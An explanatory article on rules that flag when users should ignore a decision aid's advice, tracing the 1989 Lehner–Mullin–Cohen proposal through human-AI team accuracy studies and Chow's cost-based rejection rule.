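# Rules that tell users when to ignore an AI system's advice

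## What is a rule for ignoring advice?

A decision aid is any computer system that recommends an answer or action to a person, who may accept or reject it. Decision aids make mistakes, and users often cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. One remedy is to give the system a second set of rules that check its recommendations and warn users when they should probably ignore one. Such a rule is called a metarule, which means a rule about the use of other rules or of a system's output. The warning it produces for a particular case is called a flag.

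Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) made the proposal in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* They used "decision aid" for advisory systems from research on information systems, the psychology of judgment, and artificial intelligence. They contrasted these systems with devices like an autopilot, which a good pilot simply trusts in good weather, and wrote that an infallible advisory system is "almost a contradiction in terms".

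Many more people now take advice from such systems. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, published in October 2026, describes how 950,000 American clinicians used one AI adviser, OpenEvidence. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. Doctors also use AI for tasks other than advice. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that over 80% of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally, mostly for documentation and summaries. But the OpenEvidence users often asked about topics outside their specialty, where clinicians are least able to check an answer.

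### One aid, three patients

In this invented example, a hospital uses an aid to distinguish bacterial from viral chest infections. The aid starts from a 40% chance that the infection is bacterial, adjusts that figure for up to four findings, and recommends antibiotics if the result is at least 60%. It recommends antibiotics for each of three patients.

| Finding | Share of bacterial cases | Share of viral cases | First patient | Second patient | Third patient |
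|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 70% | 40% | yes | yes | yes |
| Raised white-cell count | 80% | 40% | yes | yes | yes |
| Shadow on the X-ray | 80% | 30% | not tested | no | yes |
| Marker in the urine | 7% | 2% | not tested | yes | no |
| Probability of bacterial infection | | | 70% | 70% | 86% |

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. A 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3. Fever is more common in bacterial cases, so finding it multiplies the odds by 70/40, or 1.75, and a raised white-cell count multiplies them by 80/40, or 2. Together they raise the odds to 7 to 3, or a 70% chance.

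The first patient's figure stays there because nobody has done the other two tests. A clear X-ray would lower it to 40% and reverse the recommendation, while one showing a shadow would raise it to 86%.

The second patient has had every test. The clear X-ray exactly cancelled out the fever and the white-cell count, and the urine marker alone raised the probability from 40% back to 70%. That increase depends heavily on the table's figure of 2% for viral patients who carry the marker. If the designers estimated it from 100 past viral patients, they saw the marker only twice. If the figure were 4%, the probability would drop to 54%, below the threshold. Raising the rate of fever among viral patients by the same two points would leave the first patient at 69%.

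The third patient has a blood clot in the lung, which can cause fever, a raised white-cell count and a shadow on the X-ray, just as an infection can. Yet he is the safest case by the aid's own numbers. All four tests were done, the aid puts the probability of a bacterial infection at 86%, and no small change would alter its advice. The aid's model includes only bacterial and viral infection, and their probabilities must add up to 100%. Findings that fit a viral infection badly therefore raise the bacterial figure, even when the patient has neither.

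This aid is a small Bayesian network, a graph of variables with probability tables that a program uses to compute the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence. One variable represents the type of infection, with an arrow from it to each of the four findings, and the probabilities come from the table above. The calculation assumes that the findings are independent of one another given the type of infection.

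*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* defines an expert system as a program that offers expert-level solutions to complex problems, can be understood by people, and can easily take in new knowledge. Its example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections. An expert system has a knowledge base, which holds knowledge from experts, and an inference engine, which applies that knowledge to a case. MYCIN's knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules: if there is evidence for A and B, conclude that there is evidence for C. To decide whether C held, the engine found the rules that conclude C and worked backwards to their conditions, asking the doctor for facts as it went. *Additional Knowledge Structures* quotes a rule that a patient under eight should not get tetracycline. The rule doesn't include the reason, so a reader cannot easily judge how broadly its condition applies.

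MYCIN had a case similar to the third patient's. McCarthy (1984) reported in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* that when a user entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. MYCIN handled bacteria missing from its vocabulary better, if crudely, by replying "unrecognized response". But that reply appears only if the user already suspects the unfamiliar organism and types its name, and users of the chest-infection aid don't type "blood clot".

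### A probability and the doubt about it

The first two patients have the same 70%, so a doctor who sees only that number cannot tell their cases apart. The 70% measures uncertainty about the infection. Higher-order uncertainty is uncertainty about the 70% itself, meaning how much it might change if someone did the missing test or corrected an entry in the table.

*Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 1987) illustrates the difference with two coins. One is ordinary loose change. The other comes from a dishonest gambler's basement, and we think it is 80% likely to be fair, 10% likely to land heads 60% of the time, and 10% likely to land heads 40% of the time. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins, but a confession from the gambler could shift the figure for the second coin by ten points.

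Modern machine-learning systems have the same gap unless their designers fill it. An ordinary probabilistic model expresses uncertainty about the outcome but "pretends full certainty" about the probabilities, according to *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025). Ordinary calibration, which checks that events given a 50% chance happen half the time, doesn't fill the gap either. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) gives the example of two groups with the same average prediction of one half. A system that reports a single probability treats the groups identically, even if the uncertainty behind the two averages is very different.

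This doubt alone doesn't give anyone a reason to reject advice. Pearl points out that someone forced to bet on the next toss of the gambler's coin, with no idea which way it might lean, has to bet as though it were fair. Likewise, a doctor who must treat the first patient immediately, with no other information, should act on the 70%. The doubt matters when there is an alternative, such as ordering the X-ray or relying on a careful examination of the patient.

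Pearl takes a medical example of this from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient at a specialist clinic may have a 10% chance of gastric cancer simply because 10% of the people referred there have it. The specialist may be unwilling to decide on that basis and may ask many more questions. If the figure is still 10% afterwards, it may be quite reasonable to go ahead with an endoscopy, since further questions would no longer change it much. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues more generally that showing the spread around an estimated rate gives a person some sense of the risk of acting on the best estimate now, compared with waiting for more information. A flagged recommendation may therefore well be right, and the case for setting it aside depends on what the user would do instead.

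### Two meanings of "metarule"

The word "metarule" had an earlier use in artificial intelligence, and the two are easy to confuse. Davis (1980), in *Meta-Rules*, describes rules that choose which other rules a program should apply. They belonged to TEIRESIAS, a program for helping experts build systems like MYCIN. The problem was what Davis called saturation: a large knowledge base may hold a hundred rules that bear on one question, too many to try them all blindly. One of his medical metarules, which Davis and Buchanan, in *Meta-Level Knowledge*, print in full, comes to this:

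> IF the infection is a pelvic abscess, and some rules mention Enterobacteriaceae (a family of bacteria) while others mention gram-positive rods (another group),
> THEN try the first set of rules before the second (strength of evidence: 0.4).

The program first collected every rule relevant to its current goal. It then ran any metarules attached to that goal, used their conclusions to sort the collected rules, deleted any rule certain to be useless, and applied the rest.

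Metarules of this type determine whether a rule is worth trying now, not whether it is valid. Davis gives the example of a ten-year-old with sudden abdominal pain, nausea and vomiting. The cause could be acute intermittent porphyria, but this metabolic disorder is rare in children and takes a lot of work to diagnose, so a physician checks for appendicitis first. The rule for diagnosing porphyria is still correct, and adding the condition "the patient is an adult" would prevent the program from ever finding the disease in a child.

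Davis fully specified only about a dozen metarules because MYCIN was still small enough to run all its rules. He conceded that the mechanism was something of "a solution looking for a problem". He also noted that he was using "metarule" in a restricted sense and that other kinds exist.

The metarules of Lehner and colleagues, who do not cite Davis, take effect after the reasoning has finished. They judge the recommendation that came out, and their result goes to the user. The 1989 paper prints no example, but for the chest-infection aid one might read:

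> IF at least half of the tests are missing, or a two-point change in any single probability would reverse the recommendation,
> THEN warn the user that the recommendation should probably be ignored.

This rule flags the first patient for missing tests and the second for the urine marker. It passes the third, whose tests are complete and whose 86% hardly changes.

### What the 1989 paper proposed

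Lehner and colleagues' proposal is two sentences long. They suggest building metarules into an aid to identify contexts in which its advice should probably be ignored. They add that an aid with a numerical method for handling uncertainty "might be able to flag" cases of significant higher-order uncertainty. They give two signs of such uncertainty: a significant amount of missing data, and a sensitivity analysis (a rerun of the calculation with altered inputs) showing that the recommendation is not robust, meaning that plausible changes in the inputs, the probabilities or the model could change it.

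The parenthesis ends in "etc.", and the paper gives no algorithm, no threshold for how much missing data is too much, and no trial of a working system. The named triggers don't include cases like the third patient's, where the model leaves out the true disease. The "etc." could be read to include them, but the two signs the paper names would not detect them.

The suggestion came from a probability analysis, which concluded that people who weigh an aid's advice case by case, but cannot tell good advice from bad, would do better to accept it routinely or ignore it routinely. Metarules were one of three ways to help people tell the difference. Another, which Lehner and colleagues called "most obvious", was to teach users how the aid works. This was the only option for which they cited an experiment, in which Lehner and Zirk had found in 1987 that even a rudimentary understanding of an expert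 system could improve performance dramatically. The third was to teach people about their own biases, such as hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. Such biases make decision makers overconfident in their own assessments, which they fall back on when they reject the aid's advice.

The three options catch different errors. A metarule can reveal that a particular recommendation depends on a 2% entry in a table, which a lecture on hindsight bias will not. The metarule gives no warning about the third patient, but a doctor who knows that the aid's model contains only two diseases has a reason to look further. McCarthy relied on the same safeguard when he judged that MYCIN did reasonably well, provided that its user had common sense and understood the program's limitations. He presumed that the physician in the cholera case would know that the diarrhoea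 also needed treatment. That is a fair presumption about a physician working in a familiar field, but a weaker one about the clinicians in the Harvard Medical School study who sought advice outside their specialty. Lehner and colleagues did not expect much help from developers, because few aids were built to show users where the aid was likely to be wrong, and developers who wanted their product adopted were unlikely to advertise its weaknesses.

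## Why can considering an aid's advice make decisions worse?

The case for metarules is based on a short calculation. Lehner and colleagues imagined a user who correctly solves 60% of some type of problem without help (the user's unaided accuracy). The user then gets a decision aid whose recommendations are right 70% of the time. The user knows that the aid makes mistakes, so they think about each recommendation before accepting or rejecting it.

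In the example, the user accepts half the recommendations but cannot tell the right ones from the wrong ones, so 70% of the accepted recommendations are right, the same share as among the rejected ones. After rejecting a recommendation, the user must solve the problem in the time left, with an accuracy of "say, 40%".

The first equation adds up the two ways of reaching a correct answer. P(a | b) means the probability of a given b.

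> P(correct) = P(advice right | accept) × P(accept) + P(user right | reject) × P(reject)
>
> = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55

The user now gets 55% right, which is worse than either the user or the aid alone. Part of the loss comes from replacing the aid's answers with less accurate ones. If rejecting advice took no time and the user stayed at 60%, the result would be 65%, halfway between the user's accuracy and the aid's. The other ten points are lost because the user spends time evaluating the advice.

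Such a user does better by accepting more of the advice. If the acceptance rate is a, accuracy is 0.4 + 0.3a, which is 60% when the user accepts two-thirds of the advice and 70% when the user accepts all of it. A user who accepts less than two-thirds would be more accurate without seeing the advice. Lehner and colleagues concluded that an aid of this type may be most useful as an automated decision maker, and admitted that this seemed to contradict the spirit of decision aiding.

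### Telling right advice from wrong

The picture changes if the user has some discrimination, meaning the ability to accept correct advice more often than wrong advice. The second equation lets acceptance depend on whether the advice is right:

> P(correct) = P(accept | advice right) × P(advice right)
>
> + P(user right | reject, advice right) × P(reject | advice right) × P(advice right)
>
> + P(user right | reject, advice wrong) × P(reject | advice wrong) × P(advice wrong)

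Suppose the user accepts 70% of correct advice and only 30% of wrong advice. In 1,000 cases, the aid is right in 700, and the user accepts 490 of those recommendations. The user rejects the other 210 and solves 84 of those problems alone. The aid is wrong in the remaining 300 cases. The user rejects its advice in 210 of them and solves 84 of those problems. That makes 658 correct answers, or 66%.

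This is better than the user would do alone, but worse than the 70% they would get by accepting every recommendation. The user rejected 420 recommendations, half of which were right, and replaced them with answers that were right only 40% of the time. Rejecting advice improves accuracy only if the user's own answers in those cases are right more often than the rejected advice.

How much discrimination would be enough? Let d be the chance that the user accepts a right recommendation, and also the chance that the user rejects a wrong one. The second equation becomes:

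> P(correct) = 0.7d + 0.4 × 0.7 × (1 − d) + 0.4 × 0.3 × d = 0.28 + 0.54d

Considering the advice beats working alone only if d exceeds about 0.59, and beats routinely accepting the advice only if d exceeds about 0.78. Even a user who never misjudged a recommendation would reach only 82%, because they would have to solve the remaining problems in a hurry.

A weaker aid can be more useful than a stronger one if users can judge it better. In another of the 1989 examples, the aid is right only 55% of the time, less often than the user, but d is 0.9. With this aid, the user's decisions are right 68% of the time, slightly more often than with the aid that is right 70% of the time and has a d of 0.7.

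Users might instead know their own limits. In the third equation, the user first decides whether they can solve the problem. If so, they ignore the aid, and if not, they accept its advice. "User right" here means that the user would be right if they tried.

> P(correct) = P(ignore aid | user right) × P(user right)
>
> + P(advice right | use aid) × P(use aid | user right) × P(user right)
>
> + P(advice right | use aid) × P(use aid | user wrong) × P(user wrong)
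>
> = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.742

The user in the third example correctly predicts their own success 70% of the time and reaches 74.2% accuracy, which beats both the aid and their own unaided accuracy. The same 70% skill at judging advice gave only 66%. The results differ because the third example assumes that the decision takes no time, so the accuracy of the user's own work stays at 60%. Putting 60% into the second equation also gives 74.2%, so the examples don't show that knowing yourself is worth more than knowing the aid.

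The arithmetic explains why the two results match. If the user's errors and the aid's are independent, both are right in 42% of cases and neither in 12%. Exactly one is right in the remaining 46%, and in those cases the user picks the right answer 70% of the time. If considering the advice took no extra time, a skill of 0.61 would be enough to beat routine acceptance. The hurried 40% raises the required skill to 0.78.

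### When the user and the aid make the same mistakes

With independent errors, at least one of the two is right in 88% of cases, so no way of choosing between them could exceed 88% accuracy. But Lehner and colleagues expected some overlap, because users and aids presumably draw on the same knowledge. They took an extreme case in which the aid solves every problem that the user can solve, and some others. With acceptance rates of 70% and 30%, accuracy was 67%, compared with 68% for independent errors, a difference they judged small.

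That comparison is wrong in two ways. The earlier example gave 66%, so the 68% looks like a misprint. The new calculation also raises the user's accuracy after rejecting advice from 40% to 60%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlapping errors. Overlapping errors reduce the result from 74% to 67% if the user's accuracy is 60% throughout, and from 66% to 61% if it is 40%.

A seven-point loss puts the user back below routine acceptance. Better discrimination would not raise them above it, because the user never knows an answer that the aid lacks, so even perfect choices would give only 70%. Lehner and colleagues left such dependence out of their main analysis, but they suspected that the popular idea of designing aids to mimic human experts was misguided.

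In practice, people and AI models get many of the same questions wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave both 3,957 questions from tasks such as checking facts and spotting deceptive AI behaviour. The most common answer among three human raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. If their errors had been independent, at least one of the two would have been right on 87% of the questions, but the actual figure was 78%.

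Advice can increase the overlap between people's errors and the model's. Some raters saw Sonnet's three best candidate answers, each with a short rationale. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, these raters were 20.6% accurate, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. Their overall accuracy was almost the same as that of raters without help (61.7% compared with 62.5%) because they did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. This comparison of conditions was not a controlled test of cause and effect, but it shows how a stable average can hide a loss of useful corrections.

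*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) distinguishes between mistakes that doctors copy from an AI assistant and mistakes they would make without it. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients, either with an assistant that suggested diagnoses or with the same assistant running hidden in the background. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses matched it if they could see it, compared with 38.8% if they could not, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

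*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves mathematically that a human-AI pair cannot beat its better member if their errors are too strongly correlated. It suggests that most pairs exceed that limit because of shared training data, similar heuristics or correlated biases. That would explain why so few teams beat their better member, but it is inferred from the theory and the record of past experiments.

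### Objections to the analysis

Lehner and colleagues argued that people are unlikely to hand over responsibility to a fallible algorithm, even if they know that its record is better than theirs. They were responding to the objection that nobody would pick and choose among the recommendations of an aid they knew to be more accurate.

In a recent trial, doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than without it, but less accurately than the AI alone. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, difficult written cases and let them list up to three diagnoses. The list included the right one in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. OpenAI's GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

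Doctors in the AI group answered first and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. They corrected their answer in only 85 of the 178 instances where they were wrong and GPT-5 was right. Of the 69 answers that were initially right, just one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The doctors therefore ended up with far more wrong answers from rejecting good advice than from accepting bad advice. They would have done better on these cases by routinely accepting GPT-5's suggestions, though each case was a tidy description built around a single diagnosis, which real patients seldom provide.

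Another objection is that thinking about advice helps users even if they reject it. A user who reads the rules that an expert system applied might learn part of the solution. Lehner and colleagues accepted that some aids may help this way, but saw no reason to assume that most do. Designers could also show this partial analysis without a recommendation, so the benefit doesn't depend on the advice. If the partial analysis is itself fallible, it is another piece of advice, and the same calculation applies.

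This reply works better for an aid that gives a fixed recommendation than for one the user can question. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. Alone, people were right 55.5% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 71% of the time. Together, they did better than either. Even a small Llama model, which was right only 39% of the time, raised people's accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone.

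Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people received an AI's recommendations and explanations but could not reply. People with advice did worse than people without it on every question that the AI got wrong. Almost all their gains came from following the AI when it was right. The 1989 equations therefore fit one-way advice fairly well, but they seem to leave out something that conversation provides.

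The least supported assumption is the drop to 40% after a rejection. Lehner and colleagues offered no data for it, and it only makes sense if time is short. In the kidney trial, participants with AI took no longer than those without it. In the family-doctor simulation, consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer, but the share in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the correct one rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. An emergency physician or a pilot may not have that extra time.

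The most important objection is that people accept good advice more often than bad. Lehner and colleagues argued that we should assume they don't, unless we have strong reasons to think otherwise. They wrote that claiming a user can tell right advice from wrong before working on the problem amounts to claiming that the less accurate problem solver can outperform the more accurate one.

That argument proves less than it was meant to. A doctor using the chest-infection aid might reject its advice after noticing a swollen leg, a common sign of a blood clot. The aid doesn't take leg swelling into account, so the doctor can be right about this patient even if the aid is more accurate on average. The assumption is more reasonable as a default for an aid that nobody has tested with its users. But the paper's own remedies would be pointless if users could never learn to do better.

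Lehner and colleagues also treated every answer as either right or wrong, to keep the analysis simple. They thought the conclusions would be much the same if answers varied in quality. They did not claim to model all the subtleties of using an aid realistically, and they called for experiments because most earlier evaluations had tested aids as a whole without isolating the effect of the advice.

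### Do people with an aid beat the better partner?

Later experiments have often measured the accuracy of the person, the AI and the two together, which are the three quantities needed for the argument. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23).

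People and AI together did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate than the people (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when the people were more accurate (g = 0.46). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

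In one experiment, people working alone were right 55% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. For classifying images of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, and people kept any answer the AI agreed with, then they chose correctly in about 60% of the hotel review cases where only they or the AI had been right. They needed 69% to match the AI's accuracy. Under the same assumptions, they chose correctly in 86% of such cases with the birds, and needed only 61% to match their own unaided accuracy.

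More recent AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second comparison rests on a small and perhaps unusual part of the research. Results also varied widely between experiments.

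Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved a condition for yes-or-no questions in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Suppose the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never abandons an answer on which both agree. The pair is more accurate than either alone only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it. This is equivalent to the earlier rule about rejected advice, because a person who overrules the AI on a yes-or-no question is right exactly when the AI is wrong.

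Five of the seven clinical datasets used a simulated AI. Clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 86% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 95% | 42% |
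| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 90% | 63% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% | 39% |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 66% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 84% | 49% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 83% | 29% |

In the first three tasks, where clinicians were more accurate than the AI, clinicians who had the AI's advice did better than either the AI or clinicians alone. In the other four, they overruled the AI too often. In the bleeding study, they kept their own answer over the AI's 1,059 times, and 649 of those answers were wrong.

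The colorectal specialists accepted more than half of the wrong advice but still did better overall. They accepted 95% of the right advice, compared with 84% in the bleeding study. Right advice is much more common than wrong advice, so a small difference in how often users accept it can outweigh a larger difference in how often they catch mistakes. The break-even calculation doesn't show this because it uses a single number, d.

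Clinicians in the table were never less accurate with advice than they were alone. They had worked out an answer before seeing the AI's, so rejecting its advice did not leave them short of time. In both meta-analyses, people with AI also did better on average than people alone. So the evidence supports the milder half of the 1989 prediction, that people who choose when to follow an aid usually do worse than the better of the two would alone. The more severe result, that they do worse than either would alone, seems to need the time pressure that Lehner and colleagues built into their example.

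Some teams beat the better partner, and others come close. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with recommendations from a language model that used a conventional planning algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, people with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the clinician then received a summary of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if the AI gave its opinion first and 82% if it went second, compared with 75% with the usual reference tools. The AI alone scored 90%, but the trial was too small to establish that it did better than the clinicians who used it.

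### Does it help to know how the aid works?

*User-Interaction with Self-Learning Systems* (Tolcott, Lehner and Mullin, 1989) describes a 1987 experiment by Lehner and Zirk in which a person and an expert system had to cooperate because neither had access to all the data. Some participants learned nothing about how the system worked. Others received a general explanation of inference networks (diagrams of how evidence supports conclusions), a picture of one and a simple example.

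The participants with the explanation performed better, whether or not they solved problems the same way as the system. Among them, those whose methods differed from the system's did better than those whose methods matched. That fits the argument about shared mistakes, since a partner with a different method is more likely to have something to add. But the participants were not experts, and the task was simple enough to learn in a short training session. The experiment also forced them to cooperate with the system, so it could not show whether they would have done better by accepting all of its advice or ignoring all of it.

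Tolcott and colleagues then tried a similar idea with eight Air Force specialists who choose targets for air strikes. A simulated expert system, presented as pages in a notebook, ranked enemy airbases and the parts of each base to attack. Everyone received a briefing on the system, and half also got a one-page summary of its seven steps. Half the specialists saw maps and a separate page for each base, while the others saw large tables that compared all the bases. Each of the four combinations of briefing and display had two people.

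The specialists had to explain the system's recommendations. Those with the summary identified 111 of 172 factors correctly (65%), compared with 96 of 172 (56%) for those without it. They also put 130 of 220 pairs of target components in the right order (59%), compared with 107 (49%). Neither difference was statistically significant. Individual scores on the first task ranged from 17 to 37 out of 43, so one or two able people in the summary group could have produced the whole effect.

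The study measured whether people understood the advice, not whether they knew when to reject it. For example, the simulated system gave high priority to attacking unsheltered aircraft even at bases that had only one or two, which Tolcott and colleagues admitted was contrary to any reasonable answer. Their scoring still treated the system's ranking as correct, so a specialist who saw the mistake and ranked the aircraft lower could lose points. They repeated the analysis without that item and got similar results, 64% against 55%.

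The specialists typically worked out their own solutions, often by different criteria, and questioned the system's. Lehner and colleagues had this sort of user in mind, one who won't simply hand over the decision. Whether such a person improves on the aid depends on learning where it fails, and few experiments give people the chance. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes the 74 papers in the 2024 review and finds that most of the experiments left out features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions turned out to be right. In experiments that gave such feedback, people working with AI did somewhat better relative to the better of the two working alone, though the paper describes this difference as tentative.

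## How accurate must a warning be to help?

A flag saves users from having to learn for themselves where an aid fails, but flags miss some bad recommendations and mark some good ones. Suppose users accept every unflagged recommendation and replace every flagged one with their own answer. Their results then differ from the aid's only on the flagged cases, so the flag helps if they are right more often than the aid on those cases. The same holds if a colleague or specialist answers the flagged cases instead.

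> gain in accuracy = P(flag) × [P(user right | flag) − P(aid right | flag)]

Suppose the aid gets 700 of 1,000 cases right. Flag A marks 60% of its 300 errors and 10% of its 700 correct answers, or 250 cases in total. The aid is right in 70 of these (28%). If users ignore the aid in the flagged cases and get 40% of them right, they get 100 right instead of 70, and the total rises from 700 to 730.

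Flag B catches as many errors but also marks 30% of the correct answers. It marks 390 cases in all, and the aid is right in 54% of them. The same user gets 156 of these cases right, compared with 210 for the aid, so the total number of correct answers falls to 646.

| | No flag | Flag A | Flag B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 0 of 300 | 180 of 300 | 180 of 300 |
| Correct answers flagged | 0 of 700 | 70 of 700 | 210 of 700 |
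| Aid's accuracy on flagged cases | | 28% | 54% |
| Aid's error rate on unflagged cases | 30% | 16% | 20% |
| Total right if the user gets 40% of flagged cases right | 700 | 730 | 646 |
| Total right if the user gets 60% of flagged cases right | 700 | 780 | 724 |

Lehner and colleagues assumed 40% accuracy for a user who has spent time on the advice before rejecting it. A flag that appears before the advice could save some of that time. If the user is right in 60% of the flagged cases, even flag B helps.

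Rearranging the condition shows how selective a flag has to be. Divide the share of errors that it marks by the share of correct answers that it marks. The result must exceed

> (aid right ÷ aid wrong) × (user wrong ÷ user right)

where the user's figures are those for flagged cases. For the user who is right 40% of the time, this comes to 7/3 × 6/4, or 3.5. Flag A's ratio is 6 and flag B's is 2. For the user who is right 60% of the time, the requirement drops to about 1.6, and both flags meet it.

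The required ratio rises steeply as aids become more accurate, so a flag that works well with a mediocre aid can do harm with a good one. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the user who is right in 40% of flagged cases would need a ratio of 28.5. In every 1,000 cases, Flag A would mark 95 correct answers and 30 errors, so it would help only users who were right in more than 76% of the flagged cases.

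### Cases that are hard for everyone

Users may be far less accurate on flagged cases than they usually are. The chest-infection aid's prediction for the first patient is uncertain because nobody has taken an X-ray, and the doctor lacks that information too. If a user who is normally right 60% of the time is right on only 24% of flag A's cases, the total drops to 690, and the user would do better to ignore the flag.

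The raters in Shi and colleagues' experiment were right on 62.5% of questions overall but only 36.7% of those that Claude Sonnet got wrong, which implies about 76% of those it got right. With flag A, people like these would correct 66 of the 180 flagged errors and replace 17 of the 70 flagged correct answers with wrong ones, a net gain of 49 correct answers. If their errors were unrelated to the aid's, the gain would be 86. The actual gain may be smaller than 49, because this estimate assumes that flag A doesn't also pick out the questions that people find hardest.

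### Chow's rule

Engineers building machines to read print met this problem in the 1950s. C. K. Chow's 1957 paper, which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), dealt with numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents. Poor printing could make a numeral ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject it. Rejection is a form of abstention, in which a system withholds an answer or returns several possible answers instead of one.

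Chow assigned a cost to each outcome. A correct reading costs the least, a rejection costs more and an error costs the most. The machine works out the expected cost of every possible reading, and of rejecting, and picks the lowest. If all errors cost the same, it should reject whenever the most probable reading has a chance of being wrong greater than

> t = (cost of rejecting − cost of being right) ÷ (cost of an error − cost of being right)

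Suppose that an error costs $100, a clerk's time costs $20 and a correct reading costs nothing. Then t is 20%, and the machine should answer only if its answer is at least 80% likely to be correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same threshold to show that it makes no difference whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%, because a designer only needs to know whether it is at least 80%.

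Whether a decision aid should reject a case depends partly on how often whoever takes over would be wrong. If all errors are equally bad and the user is wrong in 60% of rejected cases, the aid should answer whenever it has more than a 40% chance of being right. This is the condition for a useful flag again, applied to one case at a time. An aid with accurate probabilities should therefore never hand a yes-or-no question to this user, because the likelier of the two answers always has at least a 50% chance of being right.

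With a threshold of 20%, the chest-infection aid would give no answer for the first two patients, where it estimates a 30% chance of error. It would still give one for the patient with the blood clot, where it estimates only a 14% chance.

Chow assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they cannot be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best results if the estimates are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For example, if an aid overstates the probability of bacterial infection, its designer could set a higher confidence threshold for recommending antibiotics than for advising against them.

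### Answering fewer cases with fewer errors

A stricter threshold means fewer errors but fewer answers. Researchers describe this trade-off with coverage and selective risk, which *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) defines. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases, which is the error rate if every error counts the same. If the aid in the example withheld its flagged answers, it would have 75% coverage and a 16% error rate with flag A, and 61% coverage and a 20% error rate with flag B.

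Flag B lowers the total from 700 to 646 when the 40% user takes over, even though both flags bring selective risk below the original 30%. Selective risk leaves out what happens to the withheld cases, so a developer can report a lower error rate for a system that makes its users' decisions worse.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the trade-off curve equals the threshold. At a threshold of 30%, rejecting another 100 cases removes about 30 errors. At 5%, it removes only about five, and people still have to deal with all 100 cases.

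The error rate also follows from the rejection rates at different thresholds, so designers can estimate it without knowing the right answers. Fukunaga and Kessell's 1972 paper, also in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, turned this into a check on the model. If the assumed probabilities are right, designers can use them to predict how often the machine will reject a case. A machine that should reject 10% of cases but rejects 25% has a faulty model, and designers can discover this from unlabelled cases. The check would miss a fault that didn't change the distribution of the machine's confidence levels.

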